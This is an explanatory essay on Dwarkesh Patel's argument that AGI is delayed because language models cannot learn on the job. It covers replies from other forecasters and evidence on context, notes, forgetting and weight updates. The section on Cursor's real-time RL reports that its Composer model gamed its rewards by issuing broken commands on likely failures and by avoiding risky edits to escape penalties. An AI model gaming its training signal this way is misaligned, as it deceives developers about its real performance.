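# Dwarkesh Patel's 2025 argument that AGI is not imminent because AI models cannot learn on the job

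## What Patel argued in June 2025

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work people do. In 2025, guests on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast gave forecasts of its arrival, or timelines, ranging from two years to twenty. In *Why I don’t think AGI is right around the corner*, published on 2 June 2025, Patel (2025) argued that language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, cannot get better at a job by doing it, and that this would delay their economic impact by years. He found that they lacked continual learning, the ability to make lasting improvements at tasks through experience after release, as an employee does. He has since shortened his timeline. By November 2026 he expected superintelligence (AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field) by 2030, though he still held that models lack basic learning abilities.

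Patel is an interviewer, not a researcher, but TIME's *Dwarkesh Patel* (2024), a profile in its list of the most influential people in AI, called him "vital listening for those working on the technology". He told Mercury (2024) that before interviewing Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, he would read most of the company's papers from the last couple of years and talk to a dozen AI researchers.

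### Why a released model stays as it is

A language model is a neural network, a set of simple units joined by connections of differing strength. These strengths are numbers called weights, which training adjusts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages of training. In pre-training, developers run billions or trillions of examples through the network for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model makes an error. A language model's task at this stage is to predict the next fragment of a text. Developers then fine-tune the model by training it further on extra data for a narrower purpose. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), or training by trial and error, in which the model makes attempts and the training makes the high-scoring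 ones more likely. RL is most straightforward for code and mathematics, where a computer can check the result.

A model's weights normally stay fixed after release. The model computes each reply from those weights and the text in its context window, which is the amount of text it can take into account at one time. If a user corrects a mistake, the correction becomes part of that text and can improve later replies in the session. Researchers call this in-context learning. It does not change the weights, so the correction is lost when the session ends unless a person or program saves it and feeds it into a later session.

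An AI agent that works out a hard customer request today will therefore "start from zero" when the request comes back tomorrow, as Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) put it in *Learning on the Job*. They work for a company that makes memory software for agents, so they have a stake in the complaint, but the mechanism they describe is the standard one. The obvious remedy is to update the model's weights, but they note that this takes training infrastructure, requires new evaluation and safety checks for each update, and risks catastrophic forgetting, in which a network loses earlier abilities as it trains on new material. *Responsible AI in Business* (2026) describes a conflict between making a network plastic enough to learn and keeping it stable enough to retain what it knows. Developers do update their models after release, but on their own schedule, so a customer's correction doesn't improve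 the model that customer uses the next day.

### A hundred hours of podcast tools

Patel had spent, by his estimate, over a hundred hours building small language-model tools for his podcast, and the experience made him expect AGI later than he had before. He wanted models to rewrite automatic transcripts so that they read well, pick out clips worth posting, and co-write essays with him passage by passage. These tasks suit a language model about as well as any office work does, because they are short and self-contained and involve only text, but he rated the models "5/10" at them.

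The 5/10 rating is one user's impression rather than a test result, but the argument doesn't need it to be exact. A new human editor might also start at 5/10, but would improve. Patel thought people are useful at work less because of raw intelligence than because they build up context, examine their own failures and pick up small improvements as they practise. A model might start out better than the average person at many tasks and still be less useful at work, because its user is "stuck with the abilities you get out of the box".

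He illustrated this with saxophone lessons. A child normally learns by blowing into the instrument, hearing the result and adjusting. In Patel's analogy, each student gets only one attempt. At the first mistake, the teacher sends the student away and writes detailed notes on what went wrong. The next student reads the notes and tries to play Charlie Parker from them. When that student fails, the teacher improves the notes for the next one. Patel wrote that nobody would learn the saxophone this way, however good the notes became. Each student represents a new session with an AI model, and the notes represent the prompt.

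The saxophone analogy is strong for skills that people can't put into words. It fits language tasks less well, because a model reading a style guide is more like a trained musician reading a marked-up score than a child with a first saxophone. Still, much of what Patel's editors know about his audience isn't written down, and he probably couldn't write it down himself.

He then considered how a model might acquire such knowledge. He had tried rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, and got nothing close to the improvement he saw in employees. Reinforcement learning (RL) fine-tuning changes the model's weights, but someone must first build a scored practice environment for each skill. His editors had become very good without anyone designing exercises for each part of their work. They noticed many small things and thought hard about what viewers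 liked. He could imagine a smarter model turning his general feedback into practice problems and training on them, but he thought this would be really hard to build and did not know how well it would carry over to different kinds of work.

Patel had already argued this point in May 2025, when he interviewed Sholto Douglas and Trenton Bricken, two researchers at Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, for *Is RL + LLMs enough for AGI?*. Douglas suspected that with an RL feedback loop made for the podcast, models "would get incredible" at whatever Patel wanted, but agreed that users had no way to set one up. He also explained why learning from ordinary use is tricky. When Claude writes code for him that is 90% right, he sometimes closes the suggestion and copies out the part he needs, which a system that learned from his clicks would count as a failure.

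The last candidate was memory stored as text. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, condenses a long session into a summary and continues from it. Patel expected such summaries to be brittle outside software engineering, where so much of the work is already text. Even in software engineering, he had found that Claude Code would undo an optimisation he had worked hard on with it, because the summary left out the reason for it.

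Patel did find that models could learn within a session. When he wrote essays with a model, its suggestions for the first few paragraphs were bad. After he rewrote a paragraph himself and showed the model his version, its suggestions for the next one could be good. The model learned quickly from very little, but lost what it had learned when the session ended. This suggests that models have more trouble retaining what they learn than learning it. Patel never mentions catastrophic forgetting, but solving it would not have satisfied him, because a network that absorbed new data without losing the old might still need thousands of examples where an editor needs one remark. Researchers call this sample efficiency, meaning how little data a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. Douglas told Patel there was no evidence that models matched people on it.

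### The dispute over white-collar jobs

Patel wanted to rebut Bricken's claim in the interview that even if AI progress "totally stalls", people should expect AI to automate white-collar work within five years, because the work is so valuable and data on it so easy to collect. Bricken and Douglas agreed that automation would be worth the money even if developers had to spoon-feed the model every task. Douglas thought existing algorithms would be sufficient with enough of the right data, and that the cost was trivial compared with the salaries at stake. If progress did not stall, he thought an AI that could step into a white-collar job was "almost overdetermined" within five years and very likely within two.

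Patel estimated that under 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if AI progress stopped that day. He did not derive the figure from anything or give a date by which the jobs would go, so it is not the exact opposite of Bricken's forecast. Claude 4 Opus could rewrite his transcripts, but he still paid a person to do it because the person learned his preferences. He argued that more training data would let models do more parts of more jobs passably, but firms would still be unable to use them as employees. He also did not accept that stodgy management explained why large companies had not rebuilt their work around AI. His own firm was small and enthusiastic, with nobody to veto anything, and it had the same trouble.

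The crux is what a job consists of. If it is a long list of tasks, then a developer can record people doing them, train a model on each, and spread the cost over every copy it sells. Patel thinks that much of a job cannot go on the list, because it depends on this employer, these viewers and what went wrong last week. His case rests on three claims, which can fail independently:

1. Models lack the ability to improve lastingly on the job. Fixed weights and lost sessions support this directly. It would fail if saved notes, or some other addition to a fixed model, turned out to do the same work as learning.
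2. Most white-collar jobs need that ability. His evidence is his own staff, who do editorial work in which taste counts for a lot. If the claim is wrong, automation can run far ahead of continual learning.
3. It will take years to build. Here he had the least to go on: he saw "no obvious way" to fit continuous learning into current models, which is a report from an outsider about ideas he had heard of. If a solution came early, the first two claims could both be true and matter only briefly.

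### Why he doubted agents that do taxes

The essay also discusses computer use, in which an AI operates software through the screen as a person does. Patel wrote that Douglas and Bricken expected reliable computer-use agents by the end of 2026. A user would say "Go do my taxes", and the agent would search email, shopping orders and messages, chase invoices, ask about doubtful expenses and file the form. Douglas and Bricken had been more hedged in the interview. When pressed on the full task, Douglas answered "if someone cares about it", meaning that a laboratory would have to train for the tax code. He was sure only about simpler tasks, such as filling in company expense reports.

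Patel had three reasons to bet against it, none of which depends on continual learning. An agent may need to work for two hours before anyone can tell whether it did the job right. It would get feedback only once, at the end of a long and costly attempt that also involves processing images, whereas in pre-training a model gets feedback on every piece of text it predicts. Douglas had told him that the images were not much of a problem, and Bricken had said that a good enough model could practise the hard parts of a task separately, as people do.

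His second reason was a lack of data. The internet supplied a huge amount of free text, but there is no comparable record of people using computers. He quoted Mechanize, a company that builds training environments for AI, which compared this to training GPT-4 on all the text available in 1980. He allowed that models might already have learned most of what they needed to know about menus and buttons from text, but he had seen no public evidence that they had come to need less data.

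Patel also argued that even simple ideas take a long time to develop. The Chinese company DeepSeek had published its method for training the reasoning model R1, which at a high level was to train it on mathematics and coding problems whose answers a computer can check. Yet by Patel's count, two years passed between the launch of GPT-4 and that of OpenAI's o1, the first prominent model of this type, though the preview version of o1 came out after about a year and a half. He thought computer use was a much messier problem with much less data. Douglas saw no fundamental difference between computer use and coding. He thought the laboratories had put coding first because it was more valuable and easier to score, and that they would solve computer use once they gave it the same effort.

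### Two even bets

Patel never defines AGI in the essay. He names two tasks and, for each, the year on which he would take a 50/50 bet.

The first date is 2028, for an AI that can do his small business's taxes from start to finish as well as a competent general manager could in a week. That includes collecting receipts from different websites, finding what is missing, emailing people for invoices, filling out the form and sending it to the tax authority. He thought AI's ability to use computers in 2025 was where its language ability had been at GPT-2, and going from GPT-2 to GPT-4 had taken four years. He expected impressive demonstrations in 2026 and 2027, but not an AI that could complete a week-long project.

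The second date is 2032, for an AI that learns on the job "as easily, organically, seamlessly, and quickly as a human", in any white-collar work. His example is an AI video editor, which after six months should understand his preferences, channel and audience as deeply and usefully as a human hire would. He offered no technical route to this date, but reasoned that seven years is a long time and that GPT-1 had only just come out seven years earlier. The standard is very high because it requires human speed and ease across all white-collar work, so a system could fall well short of it and still change a great many jobs.

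### "This decade or bust"

Both dates are midpoints of what Patel called "super wide" distributions. He summarized his view as "this decade or bust", meaning that if AGI did not arrive this decade, the odds for each later year would drop sharply. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, had used the same phrase in a heading a year earlier, in the chapter *From GPT-4 to AGI* of *Situational Awareness*. There he expected the same growth in computing power to produce something like drop-in remote workers.

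The reasoning starts from compute, the amount of calculation that goes into training. Patel said that compute for the leading models was growing more than fourfold a year. At that rate, it would grow about a thousandfold in five years and about a millionfold in ten, but the chips, electricity and share of the world's income available for training would run out well before it grew a millionfold. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks these resources, had examined limits including power, chip manufacturing and data, and judged the pace feasible through 2030.

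Later figures are consistent with his argument. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated in November 2026, reports that training compute for leading language models is growing 5x a year, while the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing only 2.5x a year. A laboratory can increase its training compute faster than the chip supply grows for a while by taking a larger share of the chips. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together used 20–30% of the world's AI compute in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI scaling*, so their combined share could double only about twice. Longer training runs have also increased training compute, but Epoch AI expects them to reach their sensible limit of about nine months around 2027.

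After 2030, progress would therefore have to come mostly from better algorithms. Patel expected the easy algorithmic discoveries to be used up too, at least within deep learning, the use of large neural networks that underlies current AI. He gave no figures for this claim, although the sharp drop he predicted in the yearly odds of AGI depends on it. If he is right and AGI has not arrived by 2030, the world might look fairly normal into the 2030s or even the 2040s.

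### What would follow once models can learn

Patel's premise made him cautious about the next few years, but it also led him to expect enormous changes later. Copies of a model that learns on the job could work throughout the economy and pool what they learn, so that a single AI would in effect learn every job at once. Patel wrote that such a system "might functionally become a superintelligence quite rapidly", even with no further advance in algorithms and without AI designing its own successors. This may not require human-level learning. Douglas had remarked in the interview that models a thousand times less efficient than people at learning would still be enough if companies deployed them widely.

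Patel expected some warning before AI models could learn continually as people do, because competition pushes laboratories to release what they have, and a broken early version should therefore appear well before one that works. He also had no doubt that the models of 2025 could reason. Claude Code could turn a vague description into a working application in ten minutes, and he thought the most accurate short explanation was that it had "baby general intelligence". He also took dates earlier than his median estimates seriously. He called a misaligned superintelligence (one with aims its makers did not intend) in 2028 "a totally plausible outcome" and thought it made sense to prepare for it.

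## Replies from people who expected AGI sooner

Most people who replied to Patel agreed that language models do not learn on the job as employees do, but they disagreed with him about how long that would last and how much it mattered.

### Automating AI research first

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, co-wrote *AI 2027*, an April 2025 scenario in which AI systems take over AI research and soon surpass people at everything. In a comment on Patel's essay, he wrote that he saw things in basically the same way. His median estimate for an "intelligence explosion" was 2028, a year later than his estimate when he wrote the scenario. That implied a superhuman coder, an AI that does the work of the best programmers faster and more cheaply, by early 2028. He thought this milestone roughly matched Patel's tax agent, which Patel had also forecast for 2028.

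Kokotajlo's one serious disagreement with Patel was over when AI will be capable of continual learning. Patel gave even odds by 2032, and Kokotajlo gave even odds by the end of 2028. Kokotajlo expects it sooner mainly because he thinks AI will speed up research, rather than because of anything specific to learning. He argued that research on algorithms will speed up once AI can do all the programming, and again once it can do the rest of the research. A method that seems likely to arrive in 2032 at the usual pace would then arrive within months of AI being able to do all the programming. Kokotajlo has kept to roughly this date. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel 2026), a November 2026 debate with the researcher Ege Erdil, he still put the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 above 50%.

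Kokotajlo expected continual learning to arrive gradually rather than as a single discovery. In *AI 2027*, developers fine-tune their models every week, and later every day, with a growing share of the data coming from the models' real work. He called the early version "janky", and in the scenario better methods replace it within months. A model that trains overnight would still learn more slowly than an editor who takes a hint at once, but a user's correction on Monday could improve the model they get on Tuesday.

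Patel answered this argument on 2 December 2025 in a second essay, *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*. He imagined a million copies of an "automated Ilya", named after OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever, searching for the algorithm behind general intelligence. He said the plan reminded him of the shopkeeper who loses money on every sale but hopes to make it up in volume. People have looked for this algorithm for the better part of a century, and he found it "super implausible" that a system without a child's ability to learn would find it. He added that the laboratories did not act as if they believed in the plan, since they were training models to make consultants' slides, a skill an automated AI researcher would not need.

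The remark about slides is weak evidence because some of the laboratories' customers want slides. The point about children is more serious, but it conflates two issues. A researcher can work out how to build an ability without having it, but may well need months of failed experiments to develop a sense of which one to try next, and a model that forgets each session could lack that sense.

Patel also pictured AI models working alone. A commenter on his December essay proposed a more modest scenario, in which AI only speeds up the usual research process. If continual learning is 10 to 20 years away at the current pace, but within a few years models do nearly all the coding and are good at analysing experiments, the 5 to 15 years then left might shrink to one to three. Human researchers could still supply whatever judgement the models lack. The conclusion depends almost entirely on the assumption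 of a fivefold speed-up.

### A difference of degree

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, did not expect AGI much sooner than Patel did. His median for "things going crazy" was also about 2032, and he also doubted that AI would automate white-collar work on a large scale without further progress. But he objected to Patel's claim that RL fine-tuning is not a deliberate, adaptive process like human learning. In a comment on Patel's essay, he replied that people at work probably learn by something much like RL. They notice from a colleague's feedback or from the result whether a piece of work went well, and they adjust. Developers could train a model on the same signals.

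Greenblatt thought this currently works worse for AI partly because models are poor at checking their own work in a way that holds up under training. If a model grades its own transcripts, training will also favour transcripts that exploit the model's blind spots as a grader. The other reason he gave was models' low sample efficiency, which hurts most when feedback is rare. He considered both weaknesses matters of degree and said models and RL methods were improving on both.

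Whether models lack a mechanism for learning on the job or have one that falls short matters for forecasting, because ordinary engineering can reduce a shortfall, but someone has to invent a missing mechanism. A large enough shortfall, however, has the same practical effect as having no mechanism.

Greenblatt also disagreed with what Patel concluded from the podcast tools. He wrote that simple fine-tuning with a bit of RL would probably solve those tasks, and that an AI could perhaps run the training itself, but nobody had turned this into an easy-to-use feature. He thought other limits came first for most useful tasks. The software agents of mid-2025 could not match a programmer who had three hours, usually because they became confused or managed the task badly. Agents that fail within a few hours don't work long enough for six months of experience to matter. This weakens Patel's explanation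 of why companies were getting so little out of AI in 2025 more than it weakens his forecast, because learning could become the main limit once agents stopped getting confused.

Greenblatt then did a calculation relevant to Patel's expectation of rapid superintelligence. He estimated that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ calculations in a lifetime, and that AI training runs would soon use 10²⁷, or more than 3,000 lifetimes' worth. An AI that learned as much from each example as the best people do, with similar computation, would become vastly superhuman almost at once on existing hardware. He concluded that early AGI would probably learn less efficiently than people, or would use far more computation on each example. He expected laboratories to make up for this with more data, more practice environments and learning shared across copies, and to fully automate AI research before any model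 matched the best people at learning on the job. Kokotajlo expected the same order of events, but sooner.

### Whether notes and tools are enough

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, replied to the essay almost line by line in *Dwarkesh Patel on Continual Learning*. He thought that models stuck at their 2025 level would still transform the economy, because firms would build their work around what the models could do. He also asked what level of "Skill Issue", gamers' slang for a failure that is the player's own fault, was involved with the tools that Patel rated 5/10.

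He suggested a remedy for each complaint. A few paragraphs in Patel's style had been enough to improve a model's suggestions, so Patel could collect good examples and load them at the start of every session. If Claude Code kept undoing an optimisation, Patel could add a comment to the code explaining why it was there, as programmers do for one another. For more lasting changes, he suggested LoRA, which adds a small set of trainable weights to a frozen model. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* compares this to putting sticky notes in a cookbook, and reports that it works for small updates but not for large changes in skill. He also argued that the saxophone teacher in Patel's analogy had more options than Patel allowed. The notes could run to millions of words, the teacher could build tools and divide up the task, and the same student could come back in the same state of mind as often as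 necessary.

Mowshowitz said he didn't know whether the code comments would work yet, and guessed that a full solution, which he had not built, might take ten tricks and a team. His remedies also depend on a person noticing what the model should remember and writing it down. Patel valued his editors in large part because they did this for themselves. Mowshowitz therefore makes a good case that a more determined user could have got well past 5/10, but a weaker case that the tools would keep improving without that user.

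His economic argument was stronger. Firms invest heavily in training people, and an American doctor needs a college degree, four years of medical school and four years of residency. Few companies put comparable effort into adapting an AI model, because a better one will be available in a few months. If progress stalled, that effort would become worthwhile. A developer could tune a model for legal work, then for one country's law, then for a single firm. Such specialised models could automate more jobs, which is a real problem for Patel's estimate that under 25% of white-collar jobs would disappear if progress stopped.

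Mowshowitz said he would be inclined to take the other side of both of Patel's bets. He argued that doing taxes breaks down into short steps that a person or a second AI can check, so a model in training can get feedback without first working for two hours. He also argued that the human standard is not very high, since accountants at a prestigious firm once left the city tax off his return. He thought Patel's work was not typical, because most hours of white-collar work are not bespoke.

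Among the reactions Mowshowitz collected, the researcher Herbie Bradley agreed with Patel and said that most researchers he knew saw continual learning as a big problem to solve before AGI. Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, leaned towards long timelines but doubted this reason for them. Models' inability to learn on the job looked to him like a limitation that would last until somebody found "a magic trick", as laboratories had when they applied RL to models' written reasoning.

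Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, went further than Mowshowitz. In *Contra Dwarkesh on Continual Learning*, he argued that the problem was a "nerd snipe", a puzzle that researchers find too tempting to leave alone. He thought scaling alone would produce something indistinguishable from human learning. He compared the industry to aviation, which had stopped trying to build a bird and was turning the Wright brothers' aeroplane into a 737. Language models reason differently from people, and he expected them to learn continually in their own way too. As evidence, he cited how quickly models pick up context and the improvement he had seen in ChatGPT's memory feature.

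That evidence is weak, because a chatbot can remember many facts about its user without getting better at editing for him. Lambert also held that existing models were already AGI, so his reply is only partly about when AGI will arrive. His point about the standard is stronger, since an AI might do most of an employee's work without ever learning as a person does.

Later proposals try to let models decide what to write down, instead of relying on a person. *Prosaic Continual Learning* sketches a way to train models to keep better notes. A model finishes a task and writes documentation, which a new copy then uses on the same task, similar tasks and dissimilar ones. The training rewards good performance across all the attempts, with a small penalty for length. A summary that left out the reason for the optimisation in Patel's example would score badly if the next copy undid it.

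Another route is a much larger context window. Epoch AI's *the huge potential implications of long context inference* treats windows of 10 billion tokens, or fragments of text, as one way for a model to learn after release. Windows that size would be ten thousand times larger than that of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But O'Neill and Partridge (2026) point out in *Continual learning and the post monolith AI era* that a transformer's working memory grows with its context and soon takes up more space than the model itself. They conclude that a system that learns continuously has to move what it learns from text into its weights.

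### The dilemma of December 2025

In his second essay, Patel was puzzled that people could expect AGI soon and also be excited about scaling up RL. A supply chain of companies was building practice environments to teach models how to navigate a web browser or build financial models in Excel. People don't have to practice with every program they might someday need before they start work. Patel argued that this effort is pointless if models will soon learn on the job, and that AGI is not imminent if they won't.

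Patel quoted the researcher Beren Millidge, who compared AI laboratories' use of expert training data to the expert systems of earlier decades, in which programmers wrote specialists' knowledge into software as rules. Laboratories now spend billions of dollars on worked examples from doctors and PhDs, and train models to copy the reasoning. Patel saw the same pattern in robotics. A person with very little practice can do useful work by operating today's robots remotely, which suggests that the hardware is adequate. Yet companies must gather data in a thousand homes to teach a robot to pick up dishes, because they lack an algorithm that learns as that person does.

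The dilemma leaves out two possibilities. A lab that expects models to learn on the job in three years still has reason to sell an Excel agent this year. Models might also become better learners by training in the practice environments. The commenter under Patel's essay suggested that training on enough varied tasks could produce agents that take notes and work out unfamiliar situations as they go, much as training on enough text produced common sense. Researchers could check this by testing whether models trained in more environments pick up new tasks faster.

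Patel himself considered another reply, that even a model able to learn Excel at work should learn it once in training, because teaching it separately to every copy would be wasteful. He agreed for browsers and other common tools, but answered that most jobs depend heavily on skills specific to a company. At a dinner he had heard a biologist describe looking at slides to decide whether a dot was a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only resembled one. An AI researcher at the table called this a textbook problem that "we could easily train for". Patel agreed that researchers could do this but thought it wouldn't be worth it. They would need one training pipeline for the way this laboratory prepares its slides and another for its next small task, while a human assistant would need only an explanation and some practice.

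The macrophage case answers the argument from shared training, but the strength of that answer depends on what a training pipeline costs. O'Neill and Partridge, who work for the AI infrastructure company Baseten, argue that continual learning costs more the more general it is, which would make a classifier for one laboratory's slides among the cheapest kinds of learning. Someone still has to notice that the task needs a classifier and collect the examples, and Patel argues that a job involves a hundred such tasks a day.

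The commenter proposed that the AIs do that work too. A large group of them could study where they were failing, build practice environments and retrain. They might need a thousand times more data than a person, but tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it. The commenter made an exception for skills like winning a war, because a thousand copies can't practice in a thousand different wars. The same exception partly covers work that exists in only one laboratory, which is the kind of work that best supports Patel's argument.

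Patel also doubted that more RL would bring general ability at a predictable rate. In pre-training, a model's errors had fallen along a smooth curve as compute grew by several orders of magnitude. He knew of no similar public trend for RL on checkable tasks, and accused optimists of using the pre-training trend to make their predictions about RL seem more credible. He cited an estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord that RL compute might have to grow about a millionfold to improve models as much as a new GPT generation did. Ord based this rough estimate on a few published charts.

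### Slow adoption or missing ability

Some people said AI companies had modest revenue because firms always take a long time to adopt new technology. Patel called this "cope", meaning a comforting excuse. He quoted Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, who pointed out that skilled immigrants join the economy immediately and that AGI could do the same. Patel thought AGI would be easier to take on than any employee. It could read a company's messages and files in minutes, and an employer could start another copy of a model it had already vetted instead of risking a bad hire. Knowledge workers earn tens of trillions of dollars a year, so companies would pay trillions for AI that could replace them. He estimated that the AI labs' revenue was four orders of magnitude short.

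The argument from low revenue works well against anyone who thinks the models of 2025 already equalled human workers. It is weaker against people who expected AGI soon but agreed that it had not arrived. A useful but unreliable system may need special software and reorganised work before it pays, and both take time. Patel made an exception for coding, where developers had built agents around the models. Low revenue also cannot show which ability is missing, because the confused agents Greenblatt describes would earn as little as the forgetful ones Patel describes.

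Patel conceded that if someone had shown him Google's Gemini 3 in 2020, he would have been certain it could automate half of knowledge work. He now suggested calling a system AGI only if it could fully automate 95% of knowledge-work jobs. He defended changing the criteria, arguing that each solved problem had revealed another, and he expected the same to happen with continual learning. He guessed that by 2030 laboratories would have made significant progress on it and models would earn hundreds of billions of dollars, but something else needed for AGI would still be missing.

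Patel became more of a gradualist during 2025. In June he predicted a "huge discontinuity" in the value of models once they could learn continually. In December he expected laboratories to release a first version of continual learning in 2026 and to take another five to ten years to reach the human level, and he expected competitors to copy each step. This is close to Kokotajlo's picture of crude weekly updates that slowly improve, though the two still disagreed, mostly about speed.

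### Where the sides part

Mowshowitz thinks that most office work is more routine than Patel's own work and so needs less lasting learning, and that firms will reorganise the rest. Greenblatt thinks that learning matters but was not yet the main obstacle. Agents that can work competently for weeks would test this view.

Patel disagrees with Mowshowitz and Lambert about whether text, in notes or long contexts, can hold what an employee learns. He expects the important part to get lost, while they expect enough text, with good tools, to compensate. An agent with fixed weights that kept improving for months in one workplace would be strong evidence for Mowshowitz and Lambert's view.

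The dates depend most on whether AI can automate AI research without learning as people do. If it can, Patel's 2032 milestone could arrive years early, as he accepted in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026). Lambert has become more sceptical than Patel. In *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (October 2026), he predicted that AI would automate much of the research on pre-training current kinds of models within two or three years. He did not think this would make the models "dramatically different in nature", but Kokotajlo's argument requires a difference of that kind, namely a new way of learning.

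## How well AI models learn from experience, and how the predictions have fared

Developers have four main ways to carry what a model learns on the job into later sessions. They can give the model a longer context, have it save notes, fine-tune it on one customer's data, or update its weights every few hours using data from all users. Longer contexts and notes do not change the weights, so they cannot damage what the model has already learned, but they can hold only a limited amount of information.

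### Contexts and notes

When a language model reads a text, it computes a block of numbers for each token and keeps them to refer back to later. Researchers call this store the KV cache. It preserves the session in great detail, which helps explain how one rewritten paragraph could improve a model's next suggestion to Patel. But the cache is large. In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job*, the second of two essays from June 2026, Patel used Llama 3 70B, an open model from Meta, as an example. Its cache grows by 320 kilobytes per token, about 35 million times more than the 0.075 bits per token that its weights retain from 15 trillion tokens of training text. After about 440,000 tokens, the cache would be larger than the 140-gigabyte model itself. Patel noted that an hour of video takes up around a million tokens.

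Employers often say that a new hire needs six months to become useful, so optimists ask why a model could not keep six months of work in its context. Patel objected that this would take a lot of memory, and he cited a remark by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, that a model trained on short contexts may perform worse on long ones. He also thought remembering everything was the wrong goal, because people get better at a job by condensing their experience into a few intuitions.

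Notes take up almost no storage, and a user can read and correct them, but they omit whatever nobody wrote down. Patel now relies on notes, according to an advertisement he ran with *AI researchers debate how close we are to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), a September discussion with three researchers. His team uses an agent called Grok Bot, which consults "a file of my preferences" to suggest edits and sends him its best candidates for clips. He had earlier rated models 5/10 at choosing clips. An advertisement is poor evidence of quality, and a person still reviews the clips. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel 2026), on 24 November, he said that OpenAI's GPT-6 could solve famous mathematical problems but "can't be my video editor".

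### Why new training damages old skills

A neural network uses many of the same weights for different skills. Training on new material changes the weights to reduce errors on that material, and if the old material is absent, nothing in the procedure corrects the damage to skills learned from it. This loss of earlier skills is called catastrophic forgetting. One remedy is to mix old examples in with the new ones, which means keeping the old data and paying to train on it again. Developers can also restrict an update to a few weights or penalise the model for drifting far from its earlier behaviour.

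Researchers disagree about how serious forgetting still is. Infinite Faculty's *What are the real problems of continual learning?*, an essay by an AI researcher, argues that scale and pre-training have greatly reduced it. In larger networks, the changes that different tasks require overlap less, and knowledge that seems lost is often still in the network and easy to recover. Language models also go through several very different stages of training, which would not work if each stage erased what the model learned in the one before. The publication Transformer, however, reported some evidence that larger language models forget more. Rich Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning who has co-founded a company to build agents that learn continuously, calls forgetting "totally curable" in Sequoia Capital's *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*.

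Learning on the job would require hundreds of small updates, which may damage a model's abilities even if a few large stages of training do not. In the September discussion, as summarised by the Chinese journalist 张 in *我们距离RSI还有多远？* ("How far are we from RSI?"), Charlie O'Neill, who heads model training at Baseten, said that a model repeatedly updated for one company or task begins to lose general abilities after hundreds of small updates. This happens both with ordinary fine-tuning on examples and with distillation, in which one model learns to match another's predictions. RL changes the weights much less, so it preserves more but can add little new knowledge. Beren Millidge, now chief technology officer of the AI company Zyphra, added that a model trained indefinitely eventually stops improving, so developers end up training a new one.

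### Learning from users

The clearest working example of updating a model's weights from its use in deployment comes from Cursor, which makes programming software. In *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues describe how they update the company's coding model, Composer. They collect billions of tokens of users' interactions with the current version, turn the users' responses into rewards and adjust all the weights. They then test the new version and release it if it has not become significantly worse. The cycle takes about five hours. In a comparison on live users, the method raised the share of Composer's edits that stayed in the code by 2.28%, cut dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13% and cut delays by 10.3%.

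These gains are modest, and the engineers had to stop Composer from gaming its rewards. They had at first discarded any attempt that contained a broken command, so Composer learned to issue broken commands on tasks it was likely to fail. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it was not penalized for code it had not written. Douglas had warned Patel in 2025 about misleading signals like these.

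Cursor's updates are more frequent than the weekly ones in Kokotajlo's scenario, but they do not give individual users an assistant that knows their work. Patel pointed out that the company's Tab model, which suggests code as a programmer types, learns only which suggestions people accept, and does so from more than 400 million requests a day. One user's session would provide far too little data. Jackson and colleagues say they are exploring versions for particular organisations.

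Other companies already sell training on a customer's own data. *Microsoft rolls out new first-party models* (Dotson, 2026) reported on 17 November that customers of Microsoft's Foundry platform can have experts rate an agent's work and can apply RL to supported models using their organisation's data. Engram, a start-up whose founders appear in Sequoia Capital's *Memory and Continual Learning*, wants to train what a team knows into a model's weights. The changes last, but someone has to collect the data, test each new version and guard against forgetting. Storage is a small part of the cost. Transformer compared the memory one LoRA add-on needs to that of a short iPhone video.

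Patel had hopes for a method called on-policy self-distillation. A "teacher" copy of the model has a long working session in its context, while a "student" copy does not. The student attempts real tasks, and training moves each of its predictions closer to what the teacher would have predicted. The method needs no automatic check of the result, and every token provides some guidance. Patel expected it to change the weights as sparingly as RL does. O'Neill's experience counts against that expectation, since he listed distillation among the methods that cause forgetting after hundreds of updates.

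### Two experiments on the weights

In November 2025, Google Research published Nested Learning, a network design in which some layers update as soon as new information arrives, while others change slowly and preserve what the model already knows. The publication Transformer reported that HOPE, a test model of this design with 760 million to 1.3 billion weights, beat standard transformers on a number of benchmarks. These measured how well it kept old memories, not whether it could pick up new skills in a real setting. Bing Liu, who wrote a textbook on continual learning, said Google's researchers were "probably just making the model forget a little bit less". Ali Behrouz, the paper's lead author, doubted that the design was enough by itself.

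A November 2026 paper describes a model changing its own weights. According to *Language Models Can Rewrite Their Own Weights* (2026), from the AI-written digest SnipVote, a model with 27 billion weights did this in hours on a single chip and became 6.6 percentage points more accurate on problems it had not seen. Smaller models damaged themselves, which fits the view that size protects against interference. A single gain like this does not test whether a model could keep improving for months, as Patel's video editor would have to.

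### How much more data models need than people

In Dwarkesh Podcast's *The data black hole at the center of AI*, the first of the June 2026 essays, Patel estimated how much more sample-efficient people are than models. A person hears and reads about 2,000 words an hour, or roughly 210 million words over 18 years at 16 waking hours a day, which he rounded to 200 million. Leading models train on tens to hundreds of trillions of tokens. Ten trillion tokens is 50,000 times the human figure, and 100 trillion is 500,000 times. The millionfold gap that Patel mentions requires 200 trillion.

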